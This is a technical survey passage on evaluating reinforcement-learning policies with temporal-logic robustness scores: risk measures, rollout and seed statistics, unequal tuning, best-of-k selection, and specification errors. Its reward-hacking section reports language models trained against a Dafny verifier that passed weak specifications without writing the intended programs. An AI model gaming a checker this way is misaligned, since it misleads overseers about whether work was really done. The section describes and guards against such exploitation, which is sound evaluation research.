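Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's second experiment, with a simulated four-rotor drone, lacks this strength. They normalised the two agents' returns because the rewards had very different scales, then plotted them together and reported that the formula-trained agent did better. Even after normalisation, each curve measures progress on a different reward, so the agent with the higher curve did not necessarily fly better.

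### Margin against timing

*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to a full cross-scoring table. It compares two policies for a simulated warehouse robot on a small grid. One was trained to maximise the probability that its trajectory would still satisfy the formula after a delay of up to δ steps. The other was trained to maximise ordinary robustness under the worst such delay, an objective that depends on timing as well as margin. After 10,000 training episodes, each policy produced 1,000 trajectories for scoring.

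The "Tolerates delay" column gives the share of runs that still satisfy the formula after a delay of δ. In the reaching task, where δ was 2, the robot had to get to a storage area and stay there for two steps, all within 14 steps. In the patrolling task, where δ was 1, it had to visit each of two loading stations in every three-step window.

| Task | Trained for | Satisfies formula | Tolerates delay | Average robustness | Average time robustness |
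|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Timing | 96.7% | 96.3% | 0.994 | 8.782 |
| Reaching | Margin under delay | 95.7% | 95.0% | 1.274 | 8.154 |
| Patrolling | Timing | 64.8% | 55.0% | 0.043 | −3.760 |
| Patrolling | Margin under delay | 65.7% | 56.8% | 0.079 | −3.626 |

In the reaching task, each policy does better on the kind of measure it was trained on. The margin-trained robot heads for the centre of the storage area, which increases its distance from the edge, while the timing-trained robot does slightly better on both timing measures. In the patrolling task, the margin-trained policy does better on all four measures, including the one the other policy was trained to maximise.

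Most of these leads are small, and the paper calls the differences statistically insignificant, so they deserve little weight. The paper attributes the policies' similarity to the rewards used in training. To give the robot a reward at every step, it replaced both objectives with exponentials such as e^(50x), where x is the value at that step. These are enormous when x is clearly positive and close to zero when x is clearly negative, so the two rewards are nearly the same and cross-scoring has little to detect.

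### Unequal tuning

Policies can also differ in how much work went into them. In the arm tasks, a grid search gave the hand-written continuous reward extra attempts. A search over five values for each of two coefficients, with four training seeds per setting, would take 100 training runs, against four for robustness. This favours the hand-written reward, since the best of 25 settings will look good partly by luck, so robustness's better result in the second task is more convincing. In the first task, the two rewards did about equally well, and the benefit of robustness was that it took less design work.

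In the toaster experiment, both rewards needed some tuning by hand. A reader can't tell which reward was tuned more unless the evaluation reports how many settings were tried for each, including the discarded ones.

Tuning is a particular concern when the people running a comparison have their own method in it. In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) extended their earlier comparison to eight simulated tasks. They re-implemented the reward of Li and colleagues and tested the finished policies on safety and reaching the target. None of the policies had trained on these success rates. The last three columns show how often a policy reached its target safely.

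| Task | Robustness reward: safe | Robustness reward | Original reward | Their own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 31% | 0% | 78% | 87% |
| Lunar lander | 92% | 0% | 72% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 96% | 45% | 99% | 96% |
| Two-legged walker, rough course | 98% | 0% | 29% | 85% |
| Driving alone | 38% | 32% | 74% | 73% |
| Following a car | 94% | 12% | 97% | 99% |
| Four-legged robot | 97% | 0% | 96% | 90% |
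| Humanoid robot | 99% | 0% | 99% | 74% |

Robustness did badly as a training reward here, and the result is hard to dismiss because it rests on an outside measure. Still, the comparison was not entirely neutral. Berducci and colleagues tuned the settings for one of their two learning algorithms on each environment's original reward, and did not tune them for robustness. Their own reward also ranks safety above the target and the target above comfort, the same order their evaluation uses to rank episodes.

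They also tested Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's method. It had outperformed the ordinary reward on its designers' cart-pole task, but it produced no safe episodes on the cart-pole task with an obstacle. Both results may be sound, since the tasks, learning algorithms and implementations all differ, but each method did best when its own designers tested it.

Giving each reward the same number of tuning runs and selecting the best setting for all of them by one criterion makes the comparison fairer. If that criterion is robustness, tuning also partly fits the other rewards to the measure, which reduces the advantage of the policy trained on it but does not remove it.

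### When training widens the gap between measure and goal

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in an effective but unintended way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that agents that do this are often optimising their objective exactly as specified. The paper also distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the training environment, such as a bug in the simulator. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) uses robustness as a reward and accepts that a capable learner "will exploit any flaws in the reward function".

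In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied learners that optimise an imperfect substitute for the true reward. In a wide range of environments, performance on the true reward often fell once optimisation of the substitute passed a critical point.

A gap in the formula biases the comparison because it inflates the score of the policy trained on that formula more than the scores of the other policies. The bowl-pushing policies, which had not trained on the formula, got their highest scores when they accidentally missed the bowl. A policy trained on the formula would probably have learned to avoid the bowl, and would then have ranked first under the same formula.

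Under the discrete reward, a policy can score higher by taking a shortcut through an obstacle. Min/max robustness rules out this exploit because a violation never scores above zero. A policy that exploits the measure must therefore satisfy the formula, either by doing something the formula fails to forbid or by taking advantage of a fault in the simulator.

Clear documented cases of a robot policy exploiting a robustness reward are hard to find. Some policies that Berducci and colleagues trained on robustness stayed safe but never reached the target. These are not a clear case of exploitation, because the policies also failed on the measure they were trained on. An episode that misses the target violates the formula, so its robustness cannot be positive.

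In the best-documented case of exploiting a formal specification, Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The reward came from the compiler and the verifier. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during training, but part of the gain came from weak specifications that the models could satisfy without writing the intended program. For example, a specification for sorting might require the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

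Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications. On the remaining tasks, a revised training method that let the models respond to the verifier's feedback raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the method had both changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result was exploitation. The verifier had checked every success in the first run, but its checks didn't reveal the exploitation because each program met its specification.

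### Safeguards

The most useful protection is an outcome measure that no policy trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward, and gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for covering users by hovering near them while its battery runs dangerously low. A log of battery levels would reveal the problem. In the toaster experiment, the ten final trials on the robot provided such a measure. The outcome measure should not simply reuse the quantities in the formula, because the policy trained on the formula would then keep much of its advantage.

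A *held-out specification* is a second formula for the same task, not used in training. In the first arm task, the goal part of the training formula depends only on the last step. A held-out formula could require the gripper to reach the goal by step 100 and stay there for 50 steps, with the obstacles in new positions. A policy that reaches the goal only at the very end would score well on the training formula and fail this one. The held-out formula must follow from the task as everybody understood it beforehand, because failing an unstated requirement is not evidence of exploitation. Several held-out formulas are better than one, because a single formula can favour a rival by chance. The example here suits the discrete reward, which gives credit for every step near the goal.

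The training specification should be final before training starts. When the formula is also one policy's reward, a designer who adjusts a threshold because that policy isn't learning changes both the reward and the measure, and ends up with a measure that the designer already knows the policy does well on. If an error in the formula forces a change, the designer should retrain the policy that used it, rescore all the others, and publish the results under both versions.

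## From scored trajectories to a verdict on policies

Scoring the rollouts gives each policy a list of robustness values, and comparing policies means deciding from these lists which policy is better. The values vary because starting states, sensor noise and random actions differ between rollouts. Each policy therefore has a distribution of scores, and two reasonable ways of summarizing it can lead to different rankings. With few rollouts or few training runs, a policy may also come out ahead by chance.

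### Average score and satisfaction rate

The *mean robustness* is the average score of a policy's rollouts. Two *conditional means* describe the successes and the failures separately: m₊ is the average score of the rollouts above zero, and m₋ is the average of those below. If no rollout scores exactly zero and p is the satisfaction rate,

mean robustness = p × m₊ + (1 − p) × m₋.

Bartocci and colleagues computed all four numbers for the chemical reaction in which the number of molecules must reach 300 and stay there. The reaction starts with 247 molecules and settles at either a high or a low level. The satisfaction rate was 0.4552, and the conditional means were 169.89 and −239.52. The formula gives 0.4552 × 169.89 − 0.5448 × 239.52 = −53.16, which matches the published mean of −53.15 up to rounding.

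The runs form one group far above zero and another far below, so a score of −53 does not describe a typical run. The satisfaction rate doesn't show the two groups either because, as Bartocci and colleagues point out, a reaction that hovered around 300 molecules could satisfy the formula just as often. A histogram of the scores would distinguish the two cases.

The mean score and the satisfaction rate can also rank policies differently. Suppose policy A scores 0.05 in 90% of its runs and −1.0 in the other 10%, while policy B scores 0.4 in half of its runs and −0.1 in the other half. A's mean is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.055 and B's is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so B has the higher mean even though A satisfies the specification far more often.

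Which policy is better depends on how much differences in score matter. If 0.05 is enough clearance and every collision is equally bad, we can cap the scores at 0.05 and raise any scores below −0.1 to −0.1. A's mean then becomes 0.035 and B's becomes −0.025, so A is better. If a score of −1.0 means a wrecked robot and −0.1 means a scratch, B may be the better choice even though it fails half the time.

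Conditional means are useful for describing failures but unsafe for ranking policies. If a tenth of all A's runs dropped from 0.05 to −0.1, the mean score of its failures would rise from −1.0 to −0.55, even though no run improved.

### Judging a policy by its bad runs

*Risk measures* summarise a distribution with emphasis on its bad outcomes. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applies them to robustness multiplied by −1, so lower values are better and a negative value is a safety margin.

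The *value-at-risk* at level β is the smallest number c such that a run's negated robustness is at most c with probability at least β. Lindemann and colleagues give the example of a capacitor in a circuit with uncertain resistance. The capacitor starts at 5 volts and must have dropped to 1 volt or less after two seconds. The value-at-risk at level 0.9 is about −0.38, so at least 90% of runs have a robustness of about 0.38 or more. If the value-at-risk at level β is negative, the satisfaction rate is at least β.

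The value-at-risk ignores how bad the runs beyond level β are. The *conditional value-at-risk* is the average cost over the worst 1 − β of runs, so at level 0.9 it averages the worst tenth. For the two policies above, the summaries are:

| Summary | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rate | 90% | 50% | A |
| Mean robustness | −0.055 | 0.15 | B |
| Value-at-risk, level 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.1 | A |
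| Value-at-risk, level 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.1 | B |
| Conditional value-at-risk, level 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | B |

A's severe failures make up exactly the worst 10% of its runs, so the value-at-risk just misses them at the 0.9 level but falls among them at 0.95. Choosing the level after seeing the scores could therefore make either policy win, so the plan should specify the summary and level along with the formula and its thresholds.

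The method of Lindemann and colleagues works with any *monotone* risk measure. Monotone means that if one policy's cost is never higher than another's under the same circumstances, its risk isn't higher either. The mean cost and both forms of value-at-risk are monotone, but the average score of a policy's failures is not, as the example of A's extra failures shows.

Value-at-risk has another advantage over the mean when the scale of the scores is hard to justify. Applying an increasing function to all the final scores, such as a square root to compress large margins, doesn't change the order of the runs, so two policies keep their order by value-at-risk at any given level. Their order by mean can flip. Value-at-risk doesn't solve the problem of mixed units inside a formula.

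#### Six paths past uncertain obstacles

Lindemann and colleagues tested the measures on six fixed paths for a delivery robot. The robot must visit two regions in order, within set times, and avoid two obstacles. Four of the paths score 0.25 when the obstacles' positions are known. The researchers then made those positions uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 in each direction, and drew 15,000 random arrangements. The risk columns below are upper bounds that hold with 99% confidence.

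| Path | Robustness, known obstacles | Mean robustness, uncertain obstacles | Value-at-risk, 0.9 | Value-at-risk, 0.95 | Value-at-risk, 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.217 | 0.434 | 0.508 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.033 | 0.261 | 0.335 | 0.424 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.204 | −0.075 | 0.001 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.243 | −0.250 | −0.177 | −0.086 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.243 | −0.249 | −0.180 | −0.084 |
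| 6 | 0.25 | 0.250 | −0.249 | −0.249 | −0.249 |

Paths 4, 5 and 6 look the same by mean and by value-at-risk at 0.9. At higher levels, path 6 scores better than the other two because it keeps nearly its full margin in at least 97.5% of the arrangements. Paths 4 and 5 stay tied at every level. A delivery firm has reason to prefer path 6 if it can tolerate a collision in only a few runs out of a hundred, but not if it can tolerate one in ten.

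### Four lane-keeping controllers

Lindemann and colleagues also compared four neural networks trained to steer a car through a double left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. Two learned to imitate an expert controller. The other two use a *control barrier function*, which marks a safe set of states and constrains the steering to keep the car inside it. The researchers learned this function from expert demonstrations too. One network of each kind receives the car's full state, and the other receives partial information. The partial imitation network receives only the car's position and heading errors and how fast the road turns. The partial barrier network has to estimate the car's distance from the path from a dashboard camera.

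Each controller drove 1,000 times, with random starting positions and random steering errors. The five specifications were:

- *Whole drive*: always stay within 2.25 m of the intended path.
- *After 10 s*: the same requirement, from 10 seconds onwards.
- *Start*: within 5 seconds, come within 1.25 m of the path and stay there for another 5 seconds.
- *Recovery*: after 10 seconds, whenever the car is at least 1.25 m off, return to within 1.25 m in 5 seconds and stay there for 5 seconds.
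- *Heading*: whenever the car is at least 1.25 m off, turn it back towards the path within 2 seconds and hold that heading for 1 second.

The last three columns of the table show costs, so lower is better. These values are upper bounds, and Lindemann and colleagues clipped the costs at 1.25.

| Specification | Controller | Satisfaction rate | Mean cost | Value-at-risk, 0.85 | Value-at-risk, 0.95 |
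|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drive | Imitation, full | 97.5% | −0.248 | −0.168 | 0.462 |
| | Imitation, partial | 0.5% | 1.166 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | Barrier, full | 86.3% | −0.375 | 0.135 | 1.125 |
| | Barrier, partial | 36.4% | 0.357 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| After 10 s | Imitation, full | 97.5% | −0.254 | −0.168 | 0.462 |
| | Imitation, partial | 0.5% | 1.153 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | Barrier, full | 100% | −0.81 | −0.944 | −0.794 |
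| | Barrier, partial | 37.7% | 0.341 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Start | Imitation, full | 100% | −0.652 | −0.584 | −0.324 |
| | Imitation, partial | 42% | 0.493 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | Barrier, full | 99.8% | −0.297 | −0.157 | 0.063 |
| | Barrier, partial | 83% | −0.221 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| Recovery | Imitation, full | 70.3% | 0.127 | 0.088 | 0.248 |
| | Imitation, partial | 2.6% | 1.226 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | Barrier, full | 97.4% | 0.129 | −0.015 | 0.055 |
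| | Barrier, partial | 0% | 1.054 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Heading | Imitation, full | 100% | −0.517 | −0.58 | −0.13 |
| | Imitation, partial | 24.7% | 0.762 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | Barrier, full | 100% | −0.553 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| | Barrier, partial | 50.3% | 0.225 | 0.43 | 1.25 |

Both full-state controllers clearly beat the partial ones. Which of the two is better over the whole drive depends on the summary statistic. The barrier controller has the lower mean cost, but the imitation controller has the higher satisfaction rate and the lower value-at-risk. Lindemann and colleagues prefer the imitation controller here because the barrier controller has a long tail of bad runs.

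Splitting the drive into phases explains the disagreement. The barrier controller breaks the 2.25 m limit only in the first 10 seconds. The imitation controller starts well but strays later in 2.5% of runs. On recovery, their mean costs are nearly identical, although one succeeds in 97.4% of runs and the other in 70.3%.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. With 1,000 runs, the 99% interval around each mean extends 0.18 in both directions. The two full-state controllers' means over the whole drive differ by only 0.13, so their intervals overlap.

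The column for level 0.95 also depends on very few runs. On the start requirement, the full-state barrier controller failed in 2 of 1,000 runs, but its bound at 0.95 is 0.063, a failing score, so the bound must come from one of those two runs. The method adds a safety allowance to the level, and with 1,000 runs this moves 0.95 to the very end of the sorted list. On heading, the imitation controller wins at level 0.85 and the barrier controller at 0.95, so this reversal also depends on the worst runs. The heading formula also mixes metres off the path with angles in radians, which makes the sizes of its scores hard to interpret.

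With this many runs, the bounds on the conditional value-at-risk were too wide to be useful. For the imitation controller's whole drive, they were −2.354 and 1.436, a wider interval than the full range of possible costs, −2.25 to 1.25. Lindemann and colleagues dropped this measure for the other four specifications.

### From the simulator to the robot

A ranking from a simulator is only useful if it also holds on the real system. Cleaveland and colleagues show that this is guaranteed when the policies' risks in the simulator are far enough apart. Suppose that real and simulated trajectories always stay within Δ of each other, so that each robustness value changes by at most Δ. Each policy's risk on the real system then differs from its simulated risk by at most Δ, so the ranking cannot reverse if the simulated risks are at least 2Δ apart. The result holds for the value-at-risk, the conditional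 value-at-risk and the mean cost.

The guarantee did not apply to the small self-driving car. Its trajectories under two sensor models drifted apart by more than 2.5 in the worst case, so the gap in value-at-risk between two controllers would have to exceed 5. The largest gap between any two of the six controllers was 0.14. The guarantee also did not apply when Cleaveland and colleagues compared two models of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. There the largest gap was about 8, and the trajectories drifted apart by more than 20 for every controller.

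A ranking can still carry over from one model to another without a guarantee that it will. Cleaveland and colleagues moved four controllers for the underwater vehicle from a simplified model to a detailed physics simulator, and the order stayed almost the same. Ranked by value-at-risk at level 0.9, only the top two switched places, and their scores in the simplified model had been almost equal.

The car controllers' ranking changed much more. Cleaveland and colleagues trained all six with a simple model of the car's laser distance sensor, then tested them with a model in which five of the 21 beams fail and with a neural network that imitates readings from a real car. The table gives the value-at-risk at level 0.9, estimated from 50,000 runs per entry. DDPG and TD3 are reinforcement learning algorithms.

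| Controller | Algorithm and neurons per layer | Simple sensor | Missing beams | Sensor learned from real readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDPG, 64 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 2 | TD3, 64 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| 3 | DDPG, 128 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| 4 | DDPG, 64 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| 5 | TD3, 128 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| 6 | TD3, 64 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

Controller 1 drops from a tie for first place under the simple sensor to last under the learned one, while Controller 6 rises from fifth to first. The rankings change because the runs measure each risk in the wrong conditions. The number of runs can't explain the change, since 50,000 runs are enough to measure each risk precisely.

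The missing-beam model predicted the order under the learned sensor better, especially on measures that reach further into the tail. Controller 4 came first on value-at-risk with missing beams but third on conditional value-at-risk, and with the learned sensor it came fourth on both. This suggests testing policies under several deliberately altered simulators and distrusting a lead that disappears in some of them. The learned sensor is also a simulation, so the table doesn't show which controller would have driven the real car best.

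Satisfaction rates have a weakness too, because a small change in scores can sometimes change them a lot. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) relates the sensitivity of a satisfaction probability to the share of trajectories that score close to zero. If the real system changes every score by at most Δ, only runs that score between −Δ and Δ can change from success to failure or back. Policy A from the earlier example scores 0.05 in all its successful runs, so a change of 0.06 could take its satisfaction rate from 90% to zero. Policy B has no scores that close to zero, so its rate would stay at 50%.

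### How many rollouts are enough

A sample mean differs from the true mean by chance, and *Hoeffding's inequality* limits by how much. If N independent scores all lie between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean is within

(b − a) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of the sample mean. In the delivery example, Lindemann and colleagues clipped the scores to between −0.5 and 0.25, a range of 0.75. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(2/δ) is about 5.3. With 15,000 rollouts the margin is 0.75 × √(5.3/30,000), or about 0.01. With 20 rollouts it is 0.75 × √(5.3/40), or about 0.27, which is more than a third of the whole range. Halving the margin takes four times as many rollouts.

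The inequality is cautious because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. An ordinary interval based on the spread of the 20 scores would often be much narrower, but it can miss rare failures. A policy that crashes in 5% of its runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 rollouts without a crash, and its scores would then look misleadingly similar. Even the toaster policy's ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%.

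Bounds on the tail need even more data. To bound the value-at-risk at level β, Lindemann and colleagues take the sample value at level β + √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). If this sum exceeds 1, no such value exists and the bound is infinite. At 99% confidence, a finite bound requires at least 265 rollouts for β = 0.9 and 1,060 for β = 0.95. Each lane-keeping controller has only 1,000 drives, so the published bounds for β = 0.95 hold with slightly less than 99% confidence.

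#### Comparing two success rates

Real robots rarely produce hundreds of rollouts. Of the three pancake policies tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, A completed the whole task in 15 of 18 runs (83%) and B in 11 of 17 (65%). They compared the two using Bayesian analysis, treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at first and then updating on the results. After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of a rate q is proportional to q^s × (1 − q)^f. Comparing the two resulting distributions gives a probability of 0.11 that B is the better policy.

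*Fisher's exact test* can be applied to the same data without a starting assumption about the rates. Nine of the 35 runs failed. If the policies were equally good and chance alone decided which runs failed, A would have three or fewer of the nine failures about 19% of the time. Both calculations favor A, but the evidence is too weak to establish that it is better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show that with ten times as many runs and the same percentages, the two distributions would hardly overlap. Readers can't tell these situations apart if a report gives only "83% against 65%".

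Both calculations assume that the evaluators fixed the number of runs beforehand. If they check the result after every few runs and stop as soon as their favourite is clearly ahead, each check is another opportunity for a lead to appear by chance. They can avoid this problem by setting the number in advance or by using a *sequential test*, which requires stronger evidence to account for the repeated checks.

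Policies with similar success rates may still fail in usefully different ways. In another test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. They succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, far too close to show which was better. But the first mostly failed by missing or dropping the bar, while the second picked it up every time and then sometimes failed to put it on the tray. These patterns can help anyone trying to improve the policies, whichever has the higher true success rate.

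#### Runs that are not independent

The formulas above assume that rollouts are independent, which may not hold when they share conditions. In the shirt-folding experiment, success depended mainly on which of the five starting arrangements the robot faced, so we learn little more from five runs of the same arrangement than from one or two. The 25 runs per policy are therefore good evidence about those five arrangements but weak evidence about crumpled shirts in general, for which the effective sample size is closer to five than to 25.

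The change of room shows the same problem on a larger scale. If the first shirt policy's success rate had still been 65% after the move, the probability of its eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. A confidence interval from the first session would have excluded the later result, because it accounts only for chance variation under unchanged conditions.

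Scores from different moments of one rollout are not independent either. Renganathan treats robustness as a process that has a value at every time step. For example, if a temperature must stay above 20 degrees for the next five time units, one can compute a score starting from each moment of a long recording. The windows overlap, so neighbouring scores share most of their data. A single cold spell affects several of them, so 200 scores from one run cannot replace scores from 200 runs.

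Starting two policies from the same states makes their scores dependent, which can make the comparison more precise. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, mainly because some starting states are harder than others. With 20 separate rollouts per policy, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of about 0.03. If both policies start from the same 20 states, one can subtract their scores state by state. If these differences have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the standard error falls below 0.005. The same number of rollouts then supports a much firmer verdict, but only if the analysis uses the paired differences.

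### Rollouts and training seeds

More rollouts measure one trained policy more precisely, but they don't show whether the same reward would produce an equally good policy if training started again from another seed. Rollouts are therefore enough for choosing between two finished policies, but showing that one reward function is better than another requires several training runs for each.

The controllers of Cleaveland and colleagues show how much training runs can differ. Controllers 1 and 4 were both trained with DDPG, have the same network size and reward, and differ only in the randomness of training. Their risks are practically equal with the simple sensor, but with missing beams they are 0.111 and 0.026. Controllers 2 and 6, which are matched in the same way but use another algorithm, have risks of 0.084 and 0.030 with missing beams. The pairs average 0.069 and 0.057, so the two algorithms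 differ much less than the controllers within either pair. Someone who had trained only controllers 2 and 4 would have concluded that DDPG was safer, while controllers 1 and 6 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

For K training seeds and n rollouts per seed, the standard error of the overall mean is

√(σ_seed²/K + σ_rollout²/(Kn)),

where σ_seed measures how much the policies' true means vary between seeds and σ_rollout how much scores vary between rollouts of one policy. If both are 0.1, four seeds with 20 rollouts each give a standard error of 0.051. Raising the number of rollouts to 1,000 per seed only lowers it to 0.050. Sixteen seeds with five rollouts each, the same 80 rollouts as before, lower it to 0.027. The additional seeds cost twelve more training runs, which is a serious obstacle on a physical robot.

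Four seeds per reward, the number Li and colleagues used, can support a claim only when the results for the two rewards hardly overlap, and any overlap weakens the evidence. If the rewards made no difference, all four policies from one reward would still beat all four from the other in 1 out of 70 cases, since there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight policies rank highest.

A sizeable difference in success rate can remain uncertain even with seven seeds. *TGPO*, whose method divides an STL task into subgoals and schedules a time for each, compares two ways of sampling these schedules. Random sampling succeeded in 80.3% of tests and the full sampling method in 89.0%, with standard deviations over seven seeds of 8.8 and 9.6 percentage points. The difference of 8.7 points is about 1.8 times its standard error, which favours the full method but falls short of the usual threshold for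 statistical significance.

### Keeping the best of several attempts

If evaluators keep only the best of k attempts, a policy's success rate can rise sharply, unless the policy behaves identically each time. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten attempts, a success rate of 10% becomes 65%, and a rate of 30% becomes 97%.

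Selecting the best of ten runs also raises average scores more for erratic policies. If a policy's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A policy with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would therefore get a best-of-ten score of about 0.18. One with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.20 would get about 0.31 and rank higher, although it violates the specification in half its runs.

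*TGPO* applies this selection only to the baselines. Each baseline makes ten attempts from each of 512 starting states and gets credit for a state if any attempt succeeds. TGPO's own policy makes one attempt per state. Before that attempt, a *critic*, a network trained to predict how well a run will go, compares many possible schedules for the subgoals, and the policy follows the one predicted to go best.

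The critic chooses a plan from predictions, which a robot could also do in practice. The baselines' selection uses the outcome, so it would require a world that can be reset or a simulator accurate enough to rehearse every run. This difference favours the baselines, so it can't explain TGPO's lead. In simulation, the full method succeeded in 86.5% of tests on a four-rotor drone and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, while most of the baselines stayed below 10% even with ten attempts.

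The selection makes the closer results hard to interpret. On the simplest system, a point moving in a plane, the best baseline reached 84.1% against 87.5% for TGPO. If the baseline's ten attempts from each state were independent, its average success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 17%, if every attempt from every state had the same chance of success, to 84%, if each state led either to certain success or to certain failure. TGPO's lead over a single baseline attempt could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 70 percentage points.

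Reporting the single-attempt rate alongside the best-of-ten rate would remove the ambiguity, and both can be computed from the ten recorded attempts. If the intended use allows several attempts, for instance because a planner can rehearse in simulation, each policy should have the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them.

Choosing the best training seed, or the best moment to stop training, inflates results in the same way. Among four equally good policies, the one with the highest measured score probably leads partly because of lucky rollouts. Evaluators can remove the bias from lucky rollouts by choosing the policy on one set of rollouts and scoring it on a new set. The new scores are a fair measure of the chosen policy, but they still overstate how well a policy from a typical training run would perform.

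## Whether the specification captures the task

More rollouts give a better estimate of how often a policy satisfies the formula. They don't help with a separate question, which is whether satisfying the formula amounts to doing the task. A computer can answer the first question from the recorded states. The second depends on what people want, and the recordings don't contain that. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which deals with specifications for computer programs, states the problem bluntly: "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". (An oracle here is a source of right answers to check against.)

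In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) distinguish between what a person intends, the sentence they write to express it, and the formula. Errors can occur both in writing the sentence and in translating it into a formula. Someone who asks a robot to deliver a parcel "quickly" has a deadline in mind but hasn't stated it, so whoever writes the formula has to invent one. In other cases, the sentence is precise but the formula is wrong.

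### How a formula can miss the task

Ye and Yin give several examples of the second kind, all from small language models that translated English requirements into STL. One model translated the requirement that a blind remain closed for the next five minutes as "eventually closed, within 300 seconds", which a blind satisfies by closing for an instant. Another model turned "either brake must be available" into "both brakes must be available", and a third formula gave a robot 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes. The domain experts who wrote the 3,556 requirements in Ye and Yin's collection also made mistakes, and had to revise 120 cases after checking each other's work.

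A wrong threshold can reverse a ranking even if the rest of the formula is right. Suppose policy A always stops 0.15 from the goal, while policy B stops 0.05 from it in 90% of runs and 0.5 from it in the rest. With a threshold of 0.2, A succeeds in every run and B in 90%, but with 0.1, A never succeeds and B still succeeds in 90%. The 0.2 threshold may be right for dropping a parcel on a doormat, but both are probably too loose for putting a plug in a socket. Evaluators who are unsure which threshold to use can report the satisfaction rate at several, since they have already recorded the distances.

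Some qualities that matter don't appear in the formula. One of the bowl-pushing policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested produced two successful rollouts that looked very different. In the first, the arm touched the bowl almost immediately and finished in 4 seconds. In the second, it moved back and forth above the bowl before making contact and took 15 seconds. They also used the gripper's speed to measure how smoothly it moved before contact. The first rollout scored −2.72 and the second −11.13, where values closer to zero mean smoother motion. Both would satisfy a formula that specifies only where the bowl ends up. A 10-second time limit would exclude the second, but a robot that waved its arm about quickly could still pass. A designer could add a smoothness threshold to the formula, but would first have to notice that smoothness matters.

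People sometimes disagree about what the task is, as the three observers of the ice-pouring robot did. The run they watched meets the criterion "the robot poured the ice into the sink" but fails a stricter one that also requires the robot to put the cup back without tipping it over. Better sensors would not have resolved this disagreement, and anyone who writes a formula for the task has to choose between the two criteria.

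Finally, a correct formula can be checked against the wrong measurements. Nobody tracked the bread in the toaster experiment, so a robot that dropped the slice on the way and opened an empty gripper at the slot would have satisfied the specification.

Random measurement errors bias "always" scores downward, because "always" takes the lowest measured margin, which tends to come from a step with a large negative error. Suppose a robot stays exactly 0.05 m from an obstacle for 200 steps, and its distance sensor has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The lowest of 200 such errors is about −0.055 m on average, so the robot's average score is about −0.005, although it never touched anything. If it had finished in 20 steps, its average score would have been about 0.013. Using the same sensor for every policy doesn't remove this bias, because slower policies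 lose more from it. "Eventually" scores are biased upward, because "eventually" takes the highest value.

### A partial specification and a full one

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* shows how much can depend on a single requirement. Its experiments used five simulated environments, from cart-pole to a robotic hand. In each, the specification concerned a single horizontal position x, such as that of the cart or the robot's fingertip, rescaled so that the same thresholds could be used in all five.

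The partial specification required the robot to move x above 3 and later below −3, while keeping x between −6 and 6 throughout. The full specification also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after any visit to either target region.

A policy needs some memory to satisfy either formula, and the methods differed in how they provided it. Three baselines gave the policy the last 5, 50 and 500 values of x, respectively. A fourth used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. The paper's method, in two versions, instead gave the policy the state of the automaton and its clocks. All four baselines received the robustness as a reward at every step. Every method used the same learning algorithm for 400,000 steps with five seeds, and was tested on 100 episodes every 5,000 steps.

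| | Partial specification | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100% | Optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates |
| Baselines | Lower satisfaction rates in four environments, competitive in the fifth | Performance fell substantially |

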